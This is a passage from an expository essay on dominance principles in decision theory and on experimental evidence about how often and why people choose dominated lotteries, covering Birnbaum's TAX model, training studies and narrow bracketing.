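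Hare offers a simple argument for the right box: the dollar is a reason to take it, and she has no reason to take the left box that isn't equally a reason to take the right. Bales and colleagues answer with a case in which this way of counting goes wrong. A charity offers someone who has lost all his clothes a voucher for a suit shop or a casual shop, and sometimes adds a suit:

| | Heads | Tails |
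|---|---|---|
| Left box | casual voucher + suit | suit-shop voucher |
| Right box | suit-shop voucher + suit + $1 | casual voucher + $1 |

Each box gives an even chance of each voucher and an even chance of a suit, and only the right box has a dollar. But only the left box can give him the casual voucher together with a suit, which he values far above every other result, so he should take the left. The example is a good objection to counting the parts of an outcome separately, but not to dominance. Dominance compares whole outcomes, and the right box doesn't dominate the left because it has no chance of anything as good as the left box's best result.

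On the other side, Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) for using dominance even when some outcomes can't be compared. Francis and Gustafsson give the fullest defence in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). They first argue against the idea that a chooser may always adopt the attitudes she knows she would have with full information. Suppose a coin is tossed, and one ticket adds a dollar to a prize if it lands heads, while another adds a dollar if it lands tails. She knows she won't be indifferent between the tickets once she learns how the coin landed, but she should be indifferent now.

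They also show that a natural strengthening of the state-by-state rule leads in a circle. Suppose an option must be chosen over another if it is never worse and is better in some state, a rule that Bales and colleagues find attractive too. Take three equally likely states and three options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ski + $1 | beach | ski |
| Second | ski | ski + $1 | beach |
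| Third | beach | ski | ski + $1 |

She must choose the first over the second because of state 1, the second over the third because of state 2, and the third over the first because of state 3. She has no preference in any of the other comparisons. The weaker rule, which permits choices but never requires them, avoids this result.

Against the weaker rule, Francis and Gustafsson build a direct argument. Add a third outcome that is worse than either holiday in every respect, such as no holiday at all. The chooser surely doesn't mind whether heads brings the ski holiday and tails brings nothing, or the other way round. The same goes for the beach holiday and nothing. Now consider four options over three equally likely states:

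| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | ski | beach | nothing |
| Option 2 | nothing | beach | ski |
| Option 3 | beach | nothing | ski |
| Option 4 | beach | ski | nothing |

Each option differs from the one above it only by swapping a holiday with nothing, so she is indifferent between the two. By transitivity, she is also indifferent between options 1 and 4, which have the same result in state 3. The *sure-thing principle* lets a chooser ignore any state in which the options have the same result, so she doesn't mind swapping ski and beach between the other two states. In Hare's case, she therefore doesn't mind whether the left box has ski on heads and beach on tails or the reverse. The right box is a dollar better than the reversed left box in both states, so it is also better than the original left box.

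This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle, but the choices that Allais described violate that principle, and rank-dependent theories give it up to allow those choices. Francis and Gustafsson think the choices are irrational, but dominance was supposed to apply whether or not they are. Rank-dependent theorists can still accept the right-box verdict by assuming directly that only probabilities and outcomes matter, but Schoenfield rejects that premise, as do Bales and colleagues. *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for such ambivalent choosers can satisfy a handful of constraints together, though each looks plausible. Because the question is still so open, taking the left box isn't clear evidence of a mistake.

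### Outcomes described too thinly

Dominance can also seem to fail because the description of the outcomes leaves out something of value. *Fairness and risk attitudes* starts from an example Peter Diamond gave in 1967. A planner has one indivisible good and can either toss a coin to decide which of two people gets it or give it to the first person. If it makes no difference who gets the good, the two policies have equally good results whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by dominance they should be equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

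A small change turns this into a dominance violation. Suppose skipping the coin toss saves £1. Giving the good directly to the first person is then £1 better in both states, so a planner who tosses the coin has chosen a statewise dominated option. Most people would say the planner has done nothing irrational and the list of outcomes was incomplete. "The first person gets the good after a fair draw" is a better outcome than "the first person gets the good through favouritism". If the outcomes are described this way, the coin toss is no longer dominated.

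But redescribing outcomes this way can excuse any choice. Someone who picks the dominated lottery G− could claim that £96 from G− is a better outcome than £96 from G+. G+ has no chance of yielding £96 from G−, so it no longer dominates. John Broome used this point in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to argue against the view that rationality requires only consistency. A person who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a could treat "a when b was the alternative" and "a when c was the alternative" as different outcomes, and their preferences would no longer be circular.

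Broome's reply limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Fairness passes this test because it is reasonable to care whether someone had a chance, but the name of the lottery that paid out £96 fails it. Regret is less clear. An unpleasant feeling is worth avoiding, but it is debatable whether someone who feels no regret should mind having missed a larger prize.

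This limit means that we must decide which preferences between outcomes are rational before we can decide whether a choice of lottery is rational, and people can disagree about that. One response is that decision theory takes the chooser's own description of what matters as given. On this view, a person who sincerely values £96 more when it comes from G− has strange tastes but makes no error. An evaluator can avoid this disagreement by settling, before anyone chooses, whose values count and what those values are. If an AI system is choosing on behalf of a user who wants only the money, it can't defend choosing G− by citing a preference of its own.

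Richer descriptions also create a problem for the argument from states, which rearranges each option's outcomes to line them up. An outcome that includes "after a fair draw" can't be moved to an option without a draw. Russell finds it dubious in general that any outcome could occur in any state. His definition by matched pairs doesn't assume this.

### Choices that affect or reveal the state

Statewise dominance is misleading when the probabilities of the states depend on the choice. Bales and colleagues give the example of someone who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that he will either die in the raid or survive it. In both cases he would rather not have spent the time in an uncomfortable shelter, so he ignores the siren. The reasoning is absurd because sheltering makes death less likely. "Dying in the raid" is not a proper state, since whether it happens depends on what he does. If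 his chance of survival is 99% in the shelter and 80% outside, neither option first-order dominates, because sheltering gives him a better chance of surviving and staying outside gives him a better chance of surviving in comfort.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, is harder because the choice doesn't affect the state but is evidence about it. A chooser may take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that visibly contains £1,000. An excellent predictor has already put £1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left the closed box empty.

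| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by £1,000 in each state. But if the predictor is never wrong, everyone who takes only the closed box gets £1 million, and everyone who takes both gets £1,000. If we calculate each option's probabilities assuming it is chosen, taking only the closed box first-order dominates taking both. Statewise and first-order dominance therefore favour opposite choices. Statewise dominance normally implies first-order dominance, but the proof uses the same state probabilities for both options, and here they differ.

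In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists take both boxes because they consider only what a choice causes, and the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theorists take one because they treat the choice as evidence about the contents. A test of dominance shouldn't depend on this decades-old dispute. Bales and colleagues consider only states whose probabilities are the same whatever the chooser does, and in those cases the disagreement has no effect.

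### Unknown and disputed probabilities

First-order dominance compares probabilities, and Tarsney assumes throughout that choosers can assign precise ones. Often they can't, but part of the principle still applies.

Statewise dominance doesn't require probabilities. If two tickets depend on whether a new drug wins approval, and one pays £10 more than the other either way, it is the better ticket whatever the chance of approval. This holds only if the choice of ticket doesn't affect whether the drug is approved.

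When the evidence narrows the probabilities without fixing them, we can represent an opinion by a set of probability functions, as Schoenfield describes, and check whether one option dominates another on all of them. Suppose the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn is between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays £100 on red dominates one that pays £100 with a known chance of 0.2, because the chance of red is at least 0.3. If the known chance is 0.5 instead, neither ticket dominates the other, because the chance of red could be higher or lower than that.

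The test has to compare options under one probability function at a time. A ticket that pays £101 on red and another that pays £100 on red both have a chance of paying out between 0.3 and 0.6, so comparing those ranges doesn't show which is better. But the first ticket dominates for each possible share of red balls. Schoenfield objects to rules that require choosing an option whenever it is better on every function, but her counterexample depends on outcomes that can't be ranked. If the prizes are sums of money and the chooser simply wants more money, an option can't be better on every function without having some chance of turning out better.

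The test can also mislead when the chooser and the evaluator assign different probabilities. An evaluator who believes a coin is fair will say that a ticket paying £11 on tails dominates one paying £10 on heads. But a chooser with good evidence that the coin lands heads 60% of the time can reasonably take the £10 ticket, since it gives her a better chance of winning at least £10. The evaluator would be wrong to mark her choice as irrational, because it reflects a different belief about the coin.

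### What a test item must satisfy

For a dominated choice to count clearly as an error, the item must meet four conditions:

1. The outcomes have an agreed ranking. Sums of money usually have one. A choice that trades a user's privacy against speed does not, unless the user has said how to compare them.
2. The probabilities are agreed, and the choice neither changes them nor provides evidence about them. A draw from numbered tickets qualifies. A forecast of how a rival company will respond to the choice generally doesn't.
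3. There are no unlisted consequences. Fees, delays and effects on later decisions all count, and so do other gambles whose results will be added to this one, because choices that look separate may have to be judged together.
4. Value depends on the outcomes alone. Nobody cares how a result came about, or else the descriptions already include it. A choice about which patient receives a kidney would fail if it listed only who lives.

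The chooser also has to believe the item's description of these things, which affects how an evaluator should write it. Someone who suspects that the organiser will never pay the £96 prize isn't choosing between G+ and G− as described.

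## How often do people choose dominated options, and why?

How often people choose a dominated lottery depends mainly on the layout of the choice. Even when the prizes and probabilities are the same, the share of people who choose it may be zero in one layout and more than half in another.

### The marble lotteries

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 people to choose between two boxes of marbles. The colour of a marble drawn at random would decide what they won or lost.

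| | White (90%) | Red (6%) | Green (1%) | Blue (1%) | Yellow (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | nothing | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Option B | nothing | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

B is at least as good as A for every colour, and all 88 people chose it. Another 124 people saw the same two lotteries with equal prizes merged:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
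|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, merged | 90%: nothing | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| Option B, merged | 90%: nothing | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

This time 58% chose A, although A pays $2.55 on average and B pays $2.75. One participant in ten, picked at random, played for real money.

Tversky and Kahneman pointed to two attractions of the merged A. It has two winning colours and one losing colour, the reverse of B. A also seems better if the marble is green, which wins $30 with A and loses $10 with B. But the boxes now hold different numbers of red and yellow marbles, so drawing a given colour is no longer the same event for both.

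Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, found two weaknesses in this experiment. With 124 people, 58% is not significantly different from an even split, so the merged version may have confused people into guessing. The two versions also differed in both their branches and how they matched colours to prizes, so either difference could have caused the change. Birnbaum varied the two separately with 157 undergraduates, using G+ and G− and a similar pair. In merged form, about 74% chose the dominated lottery whether or not the colours matched. In split form, 15% did so with matching colours and 17% without, so the colours made almost no difference.

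Changing how the probabilities were displayed also made little difference. Across four studies with 3,440 people, Birnbaum presented them as decimals, pie charts, numbers of tickets, and lists of all 20 equally likely prizes. On average, 64.3% of people chose the dominated lottery in merged form and 12.2% in split form.

One display gave the chance of winning each amount *or more*, which is what a dominance check compares. People who saw it violated dominance more often, at rates of 80% and 86% on the two pairs, against 59% and 65% in a control group that saw ordinary probabilities. They may have compared the lists line by line. G− looks better on the second line, where it gives a 0.90 chance of at least $90 and G+ gives a 0.95 chance of at least $14.

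### A recipe for violations

Birnbaum published the recipe for G+ and G− in 1997, before anyone had tested it. He derived it from a theory of how people weigh the branches of a lottery. Another pair from Birnbaum and Navarrete follows the same recipe, with a parent lottery that pays $6 with probability 0.05 and $99 with probability 0.95.

1. Splitting the low branch and raising one piece gives the better lottery, which pays $6 with probability 0.02, $8 with probability 0.03 and $99 with probability 0.95.
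2. Splitting the parent's high branch and lowering the small piece gives the worse lottery, which pays $6 with probability 0.05, $91 with probability 0.03 and $99 with probability 0.92.

Splitting the branches again, so that both lotteries have four with probabilities 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.92, makes the dominance easy to see. The better lottery then pays $6, $8, $99 and $99, and the worse one pays $6, $6, $91 and $99, so the better one pays at least as much on every branch.

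Birnbaum and Navarrete put four recipe pairs into a booklet of 134 choices and gave it to 100 undergraduates. In each pair, between 61% and 73% chose the dominated lottery, and the overall rate was 70%. If everyone had been guessing, about 6 people would have chosen the dominated lottery all four times, but 41 did. Another 9 never chose it.

The students also wrote down how much they would pay to have their chosen lottery instead of the other. For the pair above, they offered on average $11.44 more for the dominated lottery, which is worth 30 cents less. Carelessness about such a small difference doesn't explain this, because someone who saw the lotteries as nearly equal would have offered almost nothing to swap them.

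### Training people to see dominance

If people choose dominated options because they don't split the branches, teaching them to do so should help. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues disagreed about how much. Some expected a large improvement, but Birnbaum suspected that this would take a graduate-level course. His earlier surveys had found violation rates of about 70% among high school graduates, 60% among people with bachelor's degrees and 50% among people with PhDs. Even among PhDs who had read an article or book on decision making, the rate was 42%.

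They recruited 1,309 people online for their first experiment and kept 1,072 after excluding duplicate addresses and the fastest and slowest responses. Each lottery appeared as a row of tickets, lined up with the other lottery to make comparison easy. Among people who saw G+ and G− in merged form, 68% chose the dominated lottery, compared with 18% of those who saw them in split form. A third group saw another merged pair from the recipe, with prizes of £4, £8, £92 and £98, and 71% chose the dominated lottery.

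The 687 people in the two merged groups then received training. They watched an animation of the pair they had just seen and had to switch it between the merged and split views at least six times. Their instructions were to compare the two lotteries ticket by ticket. Afterwards everyone chose between G+ and G− in merged form.

After training, violations fell from 70% to 59%. Although 166 people switched to the dominating lottery, 92 switched to the dominated one. Among people who had trained on G+ and G−, violations fell only from 68% to 55%, even though they faced the same choice again.

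During the training, 463 of the 687 participants chose the dominating lottery when they saw the split view. In their next choice, when the merged display returned, 240 of those 463, or about half, chose the dominated lottery.

People who switched views more than the required six times did somewhat better. The extra practice may not be the cause, because careful people probably both switch more and choose better.

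### Five other explanations

In a second experiment, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested five possible reasons for the high violation rates and the weak effect of training. They divided 1,998 people into five groups of about 400.

| Group | Procedure | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20-second wait, no training | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| Standard | training | 69.7% | 59.2% |
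| Belief question | training, plus a question about which lottery is likelier to pay better | 77.2% | 61.3% |
| Indifference allowed | as above, with "I am indifferent" as a possible answer | 73.6% | 53.4% |
| Training first | no choice before training | – | 55.5% |

Practice does not explain the improvement in the first experiment. Everyone made a similar choice twice, but the control group's violation rate hardly changed, and the standard group improved by 11.2 points more than the control group.

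Most people who preferred G− seem to have mistakenly believed it was the better lottery, rather than liking it despite knowing it was worse. In the belief-question group, 305 of the 395 people preferred G− before training, and 294 of those 305 also said that G− was more likely to yield a better outcome. The other 11 preferred it even though they considered it less likely to do so.

Some people may have taken the belief question to mean "Which lottery is better overall?", which is close to asking for their preference again. The same group also compared two lotteries, one with the higher average and the other paying more on 16 of the 20 tickets. Only 51% said that the second was more likely to yield a better outcome, and only 39% did after training. But even if people read the belief question this way, their answers imply that they thought G− was the better lottery, so they are still unlikely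 to have chosen it against their own judgement.

When people could say they were indifferent between the lotteries, only 17 of 401 did so before training, and 74% still chose G−. Without that option, a small bias could produce a large majority even if people saw no difference between the lotteries.

People might also have stuck to their first answer to appear consistent. In the group that trained before making any choice, 55.5% chose G−, compared with 59.2% in the standard group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

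The fifth explanation is random error. People misread numbers and press the wrong button, and training might have changed how often they do so without changing what they prefer. Testing this explanation requires a way to separate errors from preferences.

### The true-and-error model

Researchers using the *true-and-error model* do this by giving people the same choice twice in one session, with other choices in between. They assume that each person's preference stays the same, so anyone who answers differently the second time has made an error at least once. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) sets out the method in detail.

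Let p be the share of people who really prefer the dominated lottery, and e the chance that someone answers against their own preference on any one occasion. If errors are independent and equally likely for everyone, then

P(dominated lottery both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(dominated lottery once) = 2e(1 − e)

P(dominated lottery neither time) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

The first line adds two groups: people who prefer the dominated lottery and make no errors, and people who prefer the dominating one and make two errors. The middle line doesn't contain p, because anyone who switches has made exactly one error, whatever their preference, so the switches alone are enough to estimate e.

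In the control group of the second experiment, 402 people chose between G+ and G− twice after the wait. Of these, 219 chose the dominated lottery both times, 47 only the first time, 48 only the second time, and 88 neither time.

1. The share who switched is (47 + 48)/402 = 0.236. Setting 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.236 gives e = 0.137.
2. The dominated lottery received 2 × 219 + 47 + 48 = 533 of the 804 choices, or 0.663.
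3. The expected share of such choices is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Setting this equal to 0.663 gives p = (0.663 − 0.137)/(1 − 2 × 0.137) = 0.724.

An estimated 72% of the group preferred the dominated lottery, although only 66% of choices went to it. Random errors push choice rates towards 50%, so when most people prefer the dominated option, the choice rate understates how many do.

Under the model, error can't account for all the violations. If nobody preferred the dominated lottery, choosing it twice would take two errors, so it should be rarer than choosing it only the first time. In the control group, choosing it twice was more than four times as common (219 against 47).

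After training, an estimated 63% of people had the wrong preference between G+ and G−, and 59% did for the other pair, compared with 72% and 74% in the control group. Training therefore changed some people's preferences, lowering these shares by 9 and 15 points, while the error rates stayed fairly similar.

These estimates assume that people who truly prefer the better option and people who truly prefer the worse one make errors at the same rate. Birnbaum drops that assumption in an invented example where 65 of 100 people choose the better option twice, 15 choose the worse option twice and 20 switch. These results fit perfectly if anywhere from about 65% to 85% of people truly prefer the better option. They still don't fit if everyone does, so even the looser model can show that some violations are real. Birnbaum also cautions that a "true" preference means whatever consistently drives someone's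 answers in a particular experiment, and the person might well change their mind if someone pointed out the mistake.

### Why splitting changes the choice

Birnbaum's explanation is that people treat a lottery as a list of branches and give each branch some attention, even if its probability is tiny. In his *transfer of attention exchange* model, known as TAX, the score of a three-branch lottery comes from four steps:

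1. Give each branch a starting weight equal to its probability raised to the power 0.7. A branch with probability 0.05 starts with a weight of 0.12, and one with probability 0.90 starts with 0.93.
2. Move a quarter of each branch's starting weight to every branch with a lower prize. This represents caution, because it draws attention towards bad results.
3. Divide each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to one.
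4. Average the prizes using these weights.

For G+ and G−, this gives:

| Branch | Prize in G+ | Weight in G+ | Prize in G− | Weight in G− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 96 | 39.5% | 96 | 36.7% |
| Middle | 14 | 27.6% | 90 | 25.9% |
| Lowest | 12 | 32.8% | 12 | 37.3% |
| Score | | 45.8 | | 63.1 |

The middle branch determines the result because it gets more than a quarter of the weight in each lottery, despite having a probability of only 5%, and it pays 14 in G+ but 90 in G−. The two low prizes in G+ together get 60% of that lottery's weight, although their combined probability is 10%.

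In split form, both lotteries have four branches with the same four probabilities, so each branch has the same weight in both. G+ pays at least as much on every branch, so it must score higher. Birnbaum gives the scores as 53.1 for G+ and 51.4 for the other lottery. The model therefore predicts that people will violate dominance in merged form but, apart from errors, not in split form.

Cumulative prospect theory can't produce this pattern, because splitting a branch leaves its total weight unchanged. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, G+ scores 42.2 and G− scores 41.9 in both forms, and no other choice of the theory's value or weighting functions would put G− ahead. Adding random errors doesn't explain the pattern either, because errors alone can't push the violation rate above 50%.

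Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested the idea more directly by asking 401 people to compare G+ with a copy of itself in which the £96 branch was split into two. The two gambles are equivalent, and 132 people said they were indifferent. But 214 preferred the copy with the split branch, and only 55 preferred the original. TAX predicts this preference because splitting a high branch gives it more weight.

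Another test listed all 20 prizes, with at most ten on a line, which split the large $96 branch in two in both lotteries. TAX then predicts a smaller advantage for G−, 4.5 points instead of 17.3. Violations averaged 53% in this format, the lowest of Birnbaum's merged conditions. This drop doesn't obviously follow from a simpler explanation, that people cancel whatever looks similar and compare the remaining $14 and $90.

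Kahneman and Tversky's earlier idea, that people first look for dominance and only then weigh the options, has less support. If people notice dominance in easy pairs, such as G+ against the parent lottery, but miss it between G+ and G−, some of them should prefer G+ to the parent, the parent to G−, and G− to G+. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues report that an earlier study by members of their team found very few people whose choices formed this cycle.

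TAX describes people's choices well, and it predicted the violations before anyone had observed them. This is good reason to think that the number of branches matters. But other mental processes could produce much the same weights, so none of this shows that people calculate powers and quarter-shares in their heads.

### Simple choices with an obvious answer

The students who chose the dominated lottery in 70% of the recipe pairs also faced 12 simpler choices in the same booklet. In these, the lotteries differed in just one prize, or one lottery gave a higher chance of the better prize. Birnbaum and Navarrete found that the students picked the dominated lottery in only 4% of these choices.

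Some people choose dominated options even when the dominance is transparent, although Tversky and Kahneman concluded from their 88 participants that everyone obeys dominance in such cases. Birnbaum gave 220 undergraduates choices between lotteries with three equally likely prizes, depending on whether a red, white or blue marble was drawn from a single urn. He lined up the prizes by colour, so participants could compare them without adding or splitting probabilities. The table gives his estimates of the share who truly preferred the dominated lottery, after correcting for error.

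| Dominating lottery | Dominated lottery | All 220 people | 89 who usually preferred sure things | Other 131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $9, $8 | $8, $8, $8 | 18% | 45% | 3% |
| $12, $12, $8 | $10, $10, $7 | 12% | 28% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $4, $4, $2 | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $5, $5, $2 | 4% | 6% | 2% |

TAX does not explain these violations. They came mostly from people who usually chose the sure payment in the other 24 of the 28 questions in each block, where neither option dominated. Each of those questions offered a safer option and a riskier one with a higher average. Birnbaum suggests that some people settled on looking for the safe option and stopped comparing prizes. This rule works for someone who dislikes risk unless the safe option is also the worse one, as in the first row.

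People who answered more consistently did not choose better, since a person can apply a bad rule consistently. When Birnbaum looked only at the more consistent people, the cautious group's estimated violation rate on the first two pairs rose from an average of 38% to between 42% and 51%. In an earlier study, 22 people answered each question 60 times, and two of them chose a transparently dominated option every time.

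### Choices that nobody designed as traps

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with tasks in which people divide money between two possible events. People can choose a dominated option in these tasks, but the tasks weren't designed to encourage that. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) examined the choices of 140 students across several such tasks.

In one example, two events are equally likely. A ticket that pays £1 if the first event happens costs £0.40, and a ticket that pays £1 if the second happens costs £0.60. Someone with £12 buys 7.5 of the cheaper tickets and 15 of the more expensive ones. Swapping the two quantities would give the same chances of the same payments for £10.50, leaving £1.50 for more tickets, so the original purchase is dominated. In general, a purchase that uses the whole budget is dominated if it includes fewer tickets for the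 event that is more likely and whose tickets cost no more, or for the event that is equally likely and whose tickets cost less.

The students made dominated choices in 13% of opportunities when they clicked on a line showing the possible purchases, and in 10% to 11% when they bought tickets with sliders. Random choices would have been dominated about 39% of the time in all three tasks. In price lists, where a student breaks dominance by switching back and forth between two columns, the rate was 8%.

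Most of these violations were slight. Many students clicked a few dozen pixels from a point that would not have been a violation, probably while trying to buy equal amounts of both tickets. Only about 1% of the choices met Williams's standard for a major violation, and 77% of the students never made one. Small slips like these are easy to make on a continuous scale, but a choice between two buttons doesn't allow a near miss, so an error on G+ and G− counts in full, however small the loss.

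Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that comparisons are hard when people must weigh advantages against disadvantages, so ordinary dominance should be easy to recognise. Their measure for lotteries divides the difference in expected utility by the total distance between the two lotteries' payoffs, matched from worst to best. If one lottery dominates, every difference favours it, so the difference in expected utility equals the total distance and the ratio is 1, its maximum.

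They tested the measure on more than a million decisions across nearly 10,000 lottery choices. When people faced the same choice twice, they changed their answer about 16% of the time when the ratio was highest and nearly 30% of the time when it was lowest. Comparisons at or near dominance were the easiest on average, though people still changed their answers on some of them.

G+ and G− are an exception that the measure can't identify. If utility equals money, the expected utilities differ by 40 pence and the total distance is also 40 pence, so the ratio is 1 and the choice should be as easy as any. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their model ignores how transparent the dominance is. The model compares payoffs after matching them from worst to best, a step that most people don't take when they see the merged lists.

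### Why the rates differ so much

A recipe pair combines three features that seldom occur together in choices that weren't designed to elicit mistakes. The two lotteries have different branches, so people can't compare them line by line. More of the dominated lottery's branches have large prizes. The averages are also so close that a rough comparison doesn't reveal the mistake. Splitting the branches removes the first two features without changing the payoffs, which is why it has such a large effect.

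Violations in transparent choices must have a different cause, such as a habit of taking the safe option, which leads to a violation only when the safe option is dominated. When people choose from a budget line, the most common cause may be imprecision in selecting a point. Someone who never makes one of these mistakes could still make the others.

No single rate therefore describes how often people violate dominance. The 70% from the recipe pairs is a poor estimate of how often people choose dominated options in daily life, because Birnbaum selected those pairs to produce violations. The roughly 10% from budget tasks may be too low for some real decisions, because insurance policies and medical treatments don't come with their outcomes already split into matching branches, and often don't come with probabilities.

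## Can separate choices add up to a dominated result?

Someone can reject every dominated option and still end up with a dominated result, because choices that are reasonable one at a time can combine badly. Tversky and Kahneman published a well-known example in 1981. People faced two decisions together, and the results of both would count:

- Decision 1: a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing (B).
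- Decision 2: a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing (D).

Neither decision contains a dominated option. But the two choices make four possible combinations, and one of them is a mistake for anyone who wants more money:

| Combination | Total result | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | −$510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25%: +$240; 75%: −$760 | −$510 |
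| B and C | 25%: +$250; 75%: −$750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25%: +$1,000; 37.5%: $0; 56.25%: −$1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together give the same chances as A and D together, but each payoff is $10 higher. Yet Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) report in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that 73% of people chose A and D when the stakes were large and hypothetical, and 60% did when they were small and real. Under prospect theory, people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so the theory predicts this pattern if they consider each decision alone. Economists call this habit of making each choice without regard to the combined result *narrow bracketing*.

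### Testing the explanation

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They divided the amounts by 100 and changed dollars to pounds, so A paid £2.40. They had promised participants a £22 fee the day before, so that a loss would feel like losing money they already had. They told participants in the instructions that the draws were independent.

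| Group | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, real payment | 53 | 28% |
| Small stakes, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Large stakes (up to £1,000), hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Small stakes, real payment, four combinations shown with totals | 45 | 0% |

The last group is the best evidence for narrow bracketing. Its members chose among the same four possible results as the first group, but the experimenters had already combined the separate choices for them, and nobody chose the dominated result.

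A survey of the general US population, with hypothetical payments, gave similar results. For the original pair in dollars, 66% chose A and D when the decisions were separate and 6% when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker also designed three new pairs. In one, A is a sure $1,500, B pays $1,000 or $2,100 with equal chances, C is a sure loss of $500, and D loses $1,000 or nothing with equal chances. A and D together yield $500 or $1,500, while B and C yield $500 or $1,600. Half of respondents chose A and D, although no combination could leave them with an overall loss.

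One pair fits the explanation less well. Its dominated combination loses $1,000 or nothing with equal chances, and the better one loses $1,000 or gains $100. About 50% chose the dominated combination when the decisions were separate, and 29% still did when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker admit they have no good explanation for this.

From the survey, they estimated that people made about 89% of their decisions with narrow brackets, assuming that everyone has the same preferences and differs only in bracketing. A rougher calculation allows attitudes to risk to vary in any way, and compares two groups that had the same 16 possible combinations, bracketed differently. By this calculation, people who consider totals and obey dominance could account for at most 33% of the choices. Education and mathematical skill made no significant difference to the violation rate.

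### Who can be led into a dominated combination

The trap doesn't require someone to be cautious about gains and bold about losses. It is enough that their caution varies with the amounts involved. Suppose a woman values an even chance of £0 or £100 at £45, and an even chance of £1,000 or £1,100 at £1,049. She is risk-averse in both cases, but less so when the sums are larger, which is a common pattern. Now offer her two decisions:

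1. A sure £46, or an even chance of £0 or £100. She takes the £46.
2. A sure £1,048, or an even chance of £1,000 or £1,100. She takes the gamble.

Her total is £1,046 or £1,146, with equal chances. If she had made the opposite choice each time, it would have been £1,048 or £1,148. She paid £4 to avoid the risk in the first decision, then declined to pay £2 to avoid the same risk in the second.

A gamble's *risk premium* is its average minus the sure amount that the chooser finds equally good, so the woman's premiums are £5 and £1. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that if adding a fixed sum to every prize changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium by more than some amount, there is a pair of independent decisions in which she gives up that amount for certain. For the typical preferences they estimated from the survey, the loss from a single pair could reach about $183.

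Among expected-utility maximisers, the only ones who escape are those with *constant absolute risk aversion*, whose risk premiums stay the same whatever sum is added. Apart from risk-neutral people, they have utility functions of the form u(x) = −e^(−rx), up to a change of scale. For independent results X and Y,

EU(X + Y) = −E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)]

so the best choice of X doesn't depend on Y, and deciding separately does no harm. But such a person would be exactly as wary of a £100 gamble with £1 million in the bank as with nothing. Economists widely agree that this isn't the best description of people's preferences.

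Rabin and Weizsäcker show that a chooser can still end up with a dominated combination if she scores each plan partly by its total and partly by its separate results. Unless her utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, some pair of decisions will lead her to such a combination, however little weight she puts on the separate results.

Even constant risk aversion can lead to a dominated result when the gambles depend on the same event. Suppose a man values an even chance of £100 at £45, whatever else he has. He chooses between £48 and a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and also between £48 and a ticket that pays £100 if the same coin lands tails. If he makes each choice separately, he takes the cash twice and gets £96, when the two tickets together would have paid £100 for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that such a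 series of choices exists for every narrow bracketer who isn't risk-neutral.

### Brackets that hold more than one choice

People may also consider some of their risks together and others separately. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study someone who sorts several sources of income into brackets, such as salary and investments in one and rental income in another. For each bracket, she uses expected utility to find the sure amount she would value as much as its risky total income. She then adds up these amounts.

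Ke and Zhang prove that if the sources can be related in any way, she satisfies dominance only if her preferences are the same as if she had put everything in one bracket. For example, if the heads ticket is an investment and the tails ticket is part of her rental income, she considers them separately and misses that their risks cancel. A risk-neutral person still satisfies dominance because the brackets don't affect her choices.

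If all the sources are independent, using several brackets can be harmless, but only if she has the same constant absolute risk aversion in each. Once we remove any divisions that don't affect her choices, she satisfies dominance for a group of income sources exactly when they are all in one bracket. In this model, putting two risks together therefore protects her from mistakes about that pair, but she can still make mistakes about any risk outside the bracket.

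### A sure loss in three trades

Inconsistent answers can also add up to a dominated result. In a *preference reversal*, someone chooses A over B but puts a higher price on B, a pattern that researchers have found in people and in language models. Let A be a 90% chance of £10 and B a 10% chance of £90. Neither dominates, and both average £9. Suppose a woman prefers A in a direct choice, but prices A at £8 and B at £12. A dealer can then offer her three trades:

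1. She buys B for £12.
2. She exchanges B for A, which she prefers.
3. She sells A for £8.

She now has no ticket and is £4 poorer, before anyone has drawn a winner. Refusing all three trades would have left her £4 better off in every state, so refusing them statewise dominates what she did.

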